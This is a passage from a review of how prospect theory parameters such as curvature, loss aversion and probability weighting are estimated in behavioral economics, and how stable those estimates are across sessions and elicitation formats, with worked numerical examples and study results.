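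The probability weights for losses are hard to reconcile with earlier work. The γ for losses is 1.58, and at the group means a 10% chance of the largest loss gets a weight of only about 0.01. Of the 143 students, 94 had this kind of curve, which underweights small probabilities of large losses and overweights large ones. This curve makes people more willing to gamble on an unlikely loss, while a β near 1 makes them less willing than the usual lower exponent would. These two unusual estimates may describe the students correctly, but estimates with such opposing effects could also arise if the data could not separate curvature from weighting. Balcombe and Fraser mention this as a possible explanation for the high β in the simpler models.

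### When different parameters fit equally well

Curvature, weighting and noise can offset one another even in simple choices. The next table shows how likely each of three imaginary people is to choose the lottery. The first two weight probabilities linearly, and the third differs from the first only in giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.148.

| Choice | α = 0.8, φ = 0.4 | α = 0.9, φ = 0.1 | α = 0.8, φ = 0.4, w(0.1) = 0.148 |
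|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $100, or $50 for sure | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% chance of $100, or $40 for sure | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| 10% chance of $100, or $10 for sure | 28% | 46% | 46% |

A higher α increases the differences in value between options, but a lower φ can return the choice probabilities to where they were. Telling the first two people apart by the second question alone would take thousands of repetitions. The third question separates them easily, but only if the researcher already knows that both weight probabilities linearly. Otherwise, a little overweighting can make the first person's choices look like the second's.

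Scheibehenne and Pachur found the same trade-off in real data. They fitted the model to the choices of 64 people, who each chose one lottery from each of 138 pairs, and found a posterior correlation of −0.92 between the group means of φ and α. Many pairs of values fit about equally well, so an estimate of either parameter is hard to interpret without the other. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne warn in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* that strong correlations of this kind impair both estimation and interpretation.

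Collecting more data of the same kind will not correct the bias caused by a wrong formula. A wrong formula for utility biases the estimated probability weights, and vice versa, which Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009) call the contamination effect in *A parametric analysis of prospect theory’s functionals for the general population*. The estimate of loss aversion, λ, is also biased. Suppose someone has linear utility, λ = 1.5, and gives an even chance a weight of 0.4 for a gain and 0.5 for a loss. They will accept a coin toss that might lose them $100 only if they could win at least 0.5 × 1.5 × 100 / 0.4 = $187.50. A researcher who assumes equal weights for gains and losses would conclude that λ is 1.875.

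Booij and colleagues criticise two earlier studies for making this assumption and using one-parameter weighting functions. They suspect this is why both studies found more curvature and less loss aversion than parameter-free methods do. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the studies also differed in their questions and subjects.

### Remedies and their costs

Most researchers deal with the unit problem by setting α = β. Balcombe and Fraser cite a count in which 221 of 302 studies with power utility did so. With this restriction, λ has the same value whether amounts are in dollars or cents, and at every stake. Scheibehenne and Pachur adopted it because of the 2011 results. But if the exponents really differ, the estimate of λ reflects part of that difference. Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues tested the restriction on the choices of Ghanaian farmers and rejected it.

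Exponential utility, (1 − e^(−ax))/a for gains and −λ(1 − e^(bx))/b for losses, avoids the problem without requiring equal curvature for gains and losses. Without λ, both curves have a slope of 1 at zero, so λ is the ratio of the slopes just below and just above zero, whatever the currency. However, λ then describes loss aversion only for tiny amounts. It also changes by a factor of a/b if the researcher leaves out the divisions by a and b, as some versions do. Exponential utility also fitted the farmers' choices worse than power utility did.

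Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues prefer to leave α and β free, calculate the ratio of losses to gains at many amounts, and average the ratios with weights that reflect how much each amount matters. The researcher still has to choose the weights and state them. Comparing studies also requires amounts with the same real value, because a ratio at 100 dollars is not comparable to one at 100 rupees.

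Better questions can reduce the trade-offs between parameters. Booij and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,935 people 27 questions, including trade-off questions to measure utility. They then fitted formulas in three stages, modeling how errors carry over from one chained question to the next. Utility came out close to linear, and λ was 1.6. This design keeps a wrong weighting function from distorting the utility estimates, but it again relies on chained questions.

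Before collecting data, a researcher can test a design by parameter recovery, which means simulating choices from plausible parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and checking whether the estimates match the original values. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart did this for a popular experiment in which people accept or reject coin tosses with various wins and losses. They used linear utility and fitted each simulated person separately. With 100 choices and a true λ of 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

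λ was recovered poorly because it traded off against a general tendency to accept or reject gambles, whatever the amounts. The share of gambles accepted was recovered almost perfectly. In a second simulation with a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 with 64 choices and 0.07 with 640. Walasek and Stewart still call this poor recovery. A spread of 0.07 would be precise enough for many purposes, but few experiments include 640 choices per person.

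A successful recovery test applies only to the parameter values and questions in the simulation. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, a conference abstract that uses prospect theory as its example, reports that some values are easier to recover than others, and that this varies with the experimental design. A recovery test also cannot reveal a wrong formula, because the same formula generates and fits the choices.

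Hierarchical estimation can hide these problems because it returns a reasonable-looking number for everyone. Suppose a person's choices fit α = 0.8 with φ = 0.4 and α = 0.9 with φ = 0.1 equally well. If the group distribution makes the first pair four times as plausible, the posterior will too, even though the person's own choices don't support one pair over the other. Scheibehenne and Pachur suggest that strongly correlated parameters shrink more for this reason. When they fixed φ in a rival model of risky choice, its utility exponent shrank far less.

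The range of a prior can also decide the result. Scheibehenne and Pachur allowed α only between 0 and 1 and used the same exponent for losses, so they could not have found the β of 1.13 in Balcombe and Fraser's simplest model. Researchers can check for this by refitting the model with a different prior and by comparing each person's posterior with the group distribution. If the two are nearly the same, that person's choices have added little information. Even someone who never saw a mixed lottery would get an estimate of λ, close to the group mean, and it would be listed with everyone else's.

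## How well estimates repeat across sessions and methods

The most direct way to check whether an estimate repeats is to measure the same people again. The result depends on whether the group average, the ranking of people or each person's value has to stay the same. Suppose three people have utility exponents of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If their exponents a month later are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the group average is unchanged but the ranking has reversed. Exponents of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 would instead preserve the ranking and give a perfect correlation between sessions, even though each person's exponent had risen by 0.2.

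The kind of stability an estimate needs depends on its use. An economist calibrating a model of insurance demand needs a stable average. A psychologist asking whether loss-averse people trade less needs people's rank order to be stable. A financial adviser planning around one client's λ needs that client's value to stay the same, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

### Why an estimate changes

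A person's estimates may differ between sessions because their preferences changed, for example after they lost their job, or because they answered inconsistently, as people do when two options are about equally good. In *Stability of risk preferences and the reflection effect of prospect theory*, Baucells and Villasís (2010) tested the same people twice and accounted for this inconsistency with a model that includes random error in each choice. Researchers can also gauge the inconsistency by splitting one session's questions into two halves and comparing the estimates, because preferences rarely change within an hour.

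Even identical answers can lead to different estimates. With power utility and Prelec's two-parameter weighting function, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is

x × w(p)^(1/α) = x × exp(−(−ln p)^γ / (αδ)).

In lotteries with only one non-zero outcome, the exponent α and the elevation δ appear only as a product. Someone with α = 0.6 and δ = 1.2 gives the same answers as someone with α = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, for every prize and every probability. If γ = 0.65 for both, they each value an even chance of $100 at $33. Lotteries with two non-zero outcomes can distinguish them, but the difference is small. For an even chance of $100 or $50, their values are only $6 apart. A few slightly different answers could therefore move someone's estimates from one pair to the other, which would look like a large change in their attitude to risk.

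Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, focus on this problem and argue that it makes stability much harder to judge than in expected utility theory with a single parameter. A researcher can reduce the risk of wrongly inferring that preferences changed by also comparing the certainty equivalents or choices that the two sets of parameter estimates predict.

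### Averages, ranks and individuals

Group averages repeat well. Zeisberger and colleagues measured 86 people twice, a month apart, and found very stable averages. The next table shows medians from two other experiments. In the first, Glöckner and Pachur (2012, *Cognitive models of risky choice*) had 64 people choose between lotteries in two sessions a week apart. Its medians come from Scheibehenne and Pachur, who re-estimated the parameters separately for each person. In the second, Wölbert and Riedl (2013, *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*) retested 53 students in Maastricht after 5 to 10 weeks.

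| Parameter | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| **Glöckner and Pachur, one week** | | |
| Exponent α | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Loss aversion λ | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sensitivity γ, gains | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity γ, losses | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Elevation δ, gains | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Elevation δ, losses | 2.46 | 2.22 |
| **Wölbert and Riedl, 5–10 weeks** | | |
| Exponent α | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity γ | 0.39 | 0.34 |

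The ranking of participants on each parameter also repeats across sessions, though less perfectly. Glöckner and Pachur estimated each person's parameters by maximum likelihood and found that every parameter correlated between sessions, most clearly in a simple version of the model. Wölbert and Riedl report rank correlations of 0.77 for α and 0.73 for γ.

The results for individuals are less reassuring, with about a third of Zeisberger and colleagues' subjects (some 29 people) showing significant instability. If nobody had changed, tests with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged about four people. Some of the other two thirds may also have changed, since tests based on noisy estimates can easily miss real changes.

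In *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023) used one random-coefficient model to study both population and individual stability in two longitudinal laboratory experiments. Population stability means that the distribution of people's parameters stays the same over time, while individual stability means that a person's parameters in one session correlate with those in another. Modelling both together is better than estimating each person twice and correlating the results, because noise in the separate estimates weakens their correlation even if preferences have not changed. The data came from Glöckner, Pachur, Murphy and ten Brincke, so the study offers a better way to analyse existing experiments but no independent evidence.

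### Why one experiment looks so reliable

Wölbert and Riedl conclude that risk attitudes are "remarkably stable", while a third of people changed in the 2012 study. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Wölbert and Riedl used a rank correlation, which can be high even when many individual values change. Judging by the published confidence interval, the students' exponents had a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the second session. With a correlation of 0.77, a prediction of someone's second exponent from their first would typically be off by about 0.2, which is the difference between mildly and clearly curved utility.

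The task also made stable estimates easier to get. Each of the 20 lotteries came with a list of 20 sure amounts, and the students could switch only once between the lottery and the sure amounts. The switch point therefore located the certainty equivalent to within about a twentieth of the distance between the lottery's two outcomes, and students could not contradict themselves within a list. All outcomes were gains or zero, so loss aversion did not have to be estimated. The model's only parameters were α and the γ of Prelec's one-parameter function, which fixes δ at 1 and so rules out the trade-off between α and δ described above. Fourteen of the lotteries had two non-zero outcomes, which helps to separate curvature from weighting.

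Combining 20 answers also made the estimates more stable. Correlations between sessions for single certainty equivalents ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, all lower than those for the fitted parameters. Wölbert and Riedl suggest that this is why an earlier study that used a single list found only moderate stability.

Their data can also be used to roughly separate noise from change. Estimates from the odd-numbered and even-numbered lotteries correlated at 0.82 for α in both sessions, and at 0.78 and 0.83 for γ. Each half contains only ten lotteries, and the standard correction for doubling the length of a test, 2r/(1 + r), raises these values to about 0.90 for α and 0.89 for γ. If noise were the only source of instability, the correlations between sessions should have been about that high. They were 0.77 for α and 0.73 for γ, so something other than noise in the answers probably changed over those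 weeks. The evidence is not strong, because with 53 people the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.86.

An estimate can be reliable but still biased. Someone who always switches near the middle of the list will do so again two months later, so the fitted γ will be stable and very low. It would reflect the person's response to the list format at least as much as their attitude to risk.

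### Does pooling help?

In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke found that individual estimates were significantly more reliable when they used information about the group than under other common methods. They explain that different sets of parameters can fit a person's choices almost equally well, so small chance differences determine which set is selected in each session. Using group information shifts the estimate towards the more common set in both sessions.

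Scheibehenne and Pachur tested the same idea on Glöckner and Pachur's data and got a mixed result. They estimated each participant's parameters from the first session, with and without pooling, and used them to predict the choices in the second. Each session had 138 pairs of lotteries, 38 of which appeared in both.

| Measure | Effect of pooling in prospect theory |
|---|---|
| Correlation of parameters between sessions | No consistent gain, and clearly lower for φ |
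| Change in parameters relative to their mean | Smaller |
| Average probability given to the actual choices | No significant difference |
| Deviance of predictions (lower is better) | 141 instead of 149, with 191 for guessing |

Shrinkage explains why estimates can become more stable without predicting behaviour any better. Suppose one person's estimated λ goes from 1.0 to 1.6 between sessions and another's from 4.0 to 3.0. If the model pulls every estimate halfway towards a group mean of 2, the first person's estimate goes from 1.5 to 1.8 and the second's from 3.0 to 2.5. Both changes have halved, but the researcher has learned nothing more about either person. In the extreme case, a researcher who gave everyone the group mean would get perfectly stable estimates but could not tell any two people apart.

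Shrinkage can also remove real differences between people. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's data, people with extreme estimates in the first session often had similarly extreme ones in the second, so these values were not just noise. The clearest case comes from the transfer of attention exchange model, a rival to prospect theory that they fitted to the same choices. The correlation of its parameter φ between sessions was 0.74 when they estimated each person separately and 0.29 with pooling. The higher correlation came partly from a few people with a high φ in both sessions, and pooling moved their estimates toward the group average.

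The two measures of prediction disagree because they punish mistakes differently. Deviance is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices, so one confident error can be very costly. Imagine someone who picks the higher-valued option in eight out of ten choices. A model with a high φ might give that option a 99% chance each time, and one with a lower φ an 80% chance:

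| Prediction for the higher-valued option | Average probability of the actual choices | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.79 | 18.6 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 10.0 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 13.9 |

The overconfident model gives the actual choices the highest average probability but has the worst deviance. Pooling lowers φ, so it tends to improve deviance and reduce the average probability. The effect was clearest when Scheibehenne and Pachur used group-level parameters to predict individual participants' choices. Compared with simple averages of the separate estimates, the pooled parameters gave the actual choices 4.1 percentage points less probability, but their deviance was about 41 points lower. Deviance deserves more weight when the goal is well-calibrated probabilities.

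Pooling is also more useful when each person answered few questions. When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only a tenth of the first-session choices, about 14 per person, the pooled version of the rival model predicted second-session choices about 4% more accurately than the separate version, even by the average-probability measure. With all 138 choices, fewer parameter values fit a person's choices almost equally well, so there was less need for group data to choose among them.

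### The same people, different questions

Prospect theory doesn't account for the format of a question, so a person's α and γ should be the same whether they choose between two options at a time, pick a switching point on a list, or state a price. This is called procedure invariance. Imai and colleagues looked for violations of it in their 812 estimates, which summarise the decisions of about 52,000 people in 69 countries.

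The averages in this literature are precise. Mean sensitivity is 0.68 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.70), and mean elevation is 0.98 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.02). But estimates differ by elicitation format, even after controls for other features of the studies. The next table compares each format with binary choices, in which people see two options at a time. Imai and colleagues code curvature as 1 − α, so their finding that curvature is 0.25 lower with certainty-equivalent lists means that α is 0.25 higher.

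| Format | Difference in α (95% interval) | Difference in γ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent list | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | −0.17 (−0.22 to −0.13) |
| Bisection (choices that home in on indifference) | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Directly stated value | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.05) |
| List in which the probability varies | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) |

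Estimates of α were 0.30 lower with menus of several lotteries than with binary choices, but 12 of the 22 estimates came from a single paper with an unusual design. For elevation, every interval for the difference between methods includes zero.

These differences can change the predicted value of a long shot by a factor of five while barely changing that of a near-certain gain. Suppose binary choices give α = 0.60 and γ = 0.75 for some group, so that lists would give about 0.85 and 0.58. With linear-in-log-odds weights and δ = 1, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $2 under the binary-choice estimates and $11 under the list estimates. A 50% chance is worth $31 and $44, respectively, and a 95% chance is worth $84 and $82.

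The pattern also fits experiments described earlier. Tversky and Kahneman used lists and found an exponent of 0.88, well above the literature average. Wölbert and Riedl's lists gave a higher α and a lower γ than Glöckner and Pachur's binary choices, but these two experiments also differed in their lotteries, weighting functions and fitting methods.

All the study characteristics together explain only 49.5% of the variance in curvature, 21.5% in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation, after allowing for sampling error. Format accounts for about 18% of the total variance in curvature and 8% in sensitivity. A new study of gains is almost certain to find γ below 1 (a probability of 99.2%), but the size of γ is hard to predict, and δ could easily fall on either side of 1. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) describe the variation between studies as "vast" in a second version of *Meta-Analysis of Prospect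 Theory Parameters*.

Imai and colleagues warn against reading the format differences as causal, since researchers who use lists may also differ from others in unrecorded ways. Comparisons across studies can mislead, as their own data show. Among cases with estimates of γ for both gains and losses, 136 had a higher γ for losses and 50 had a higher γ for gains. Yet the average raw estimate is slightly higher for gains than for losses, 0.73 against 0.71.

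Varying the format while holding everything else constant isolates its effect. Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu did this in *Is Prospect Theory Really a Theory of Choice?* (2024), presenting identical choices either in lists or one pair at a time. According to Imai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, the results support a causal effect of the format on sensitivity. This is much stronger evidence than the meta-analysis provides, because neither the lotteries nor the sure amounts can explain the difference in sensitivity.

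### Preferences or perception?

One interpretation is that people have fairly stable utility and weighting functions, and that estimates differ between formats because each format adds its own error. Evidence from repeated sessions gives this view some support. Glöckner and Pachur found that prospect theory predicted individual choices better with each person's own parameters than with fixed ones, and better than expected value and several rules of thumb did. The parameters must therefore capture something lasting about the person.

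The other interpretation is that the "something" is partly a limit on perception or calculation. Imagine that a person reads a stated probability imprecisely. Let x be its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and suppose that the reading has an error variance of s². From experience, the person expects log-odds to vary around m with variance σ². Their best guess is, on average,

m + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] × (x − m).

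This is the shrinkage formula from hierarchical estimation, applied to one person's judgment of probabilities. It is also a linear-in-log-odds weighting function, with γ = σ² / (σ² + s²) and ln δ = (1 − γ)m. If the error variance s² is half the variance of the log-odds σ², γ is 0.67, close to the average in the literature. The person in this example treats a 5% chance as larger than it is because they are unsure how large 5% is, not because they like long shots. Their γ would change with how clear the question is.

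Imai and colleagues favour explanations of this general kind and cite several experiments in support. Oprea (2024) removed the risk from the questions but kept their complexity, and people showed the same kind of insensitivity. Oprea and Vieider (2024) let people sample outcomes from lotteries whose probabilities they already knew. The samples contained no new information, yet the insensitivity disappeared. Enke and Graeber (2023) found that people's uncertainty about their own answers predicted how insensitive they were in choice lists. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) make a similar argument about utility, that noisy perception of numbers can produce what looks like risk aversion over small stakes.

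Repeating a session cannot show whether γ reflects a preference or a limit in how people perceive probabilities. Someone who finds probabilities hard to process in May will probably still find them hard in June, so a perceptual limit can produce correlations between sessions as high as a preference would. Experiments that change the question but keep the risks the same are more informative, and their results so far are evidence against treating γ as a pure preference. Preferences may still play a part, since people may differ both in what they want and in how precisely they read a question.

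The dispute matters most to anyone who wants to apply a laboratory estimate in another setting. Wölbert and Riedl asked their students about their willingness to take risks in various parts of life. The answers' rank correlations with α were 0.34 for risk-taking in general and 0.27 for financial investments, but only 0.11 for health and 0.07 for driving. A separate sample of 128 people showed a similar pattern. The students' answers about health and driving were stable between sessions, with correlations of about 0.8, so noise in those answers cannot explain their weak correlations with α.
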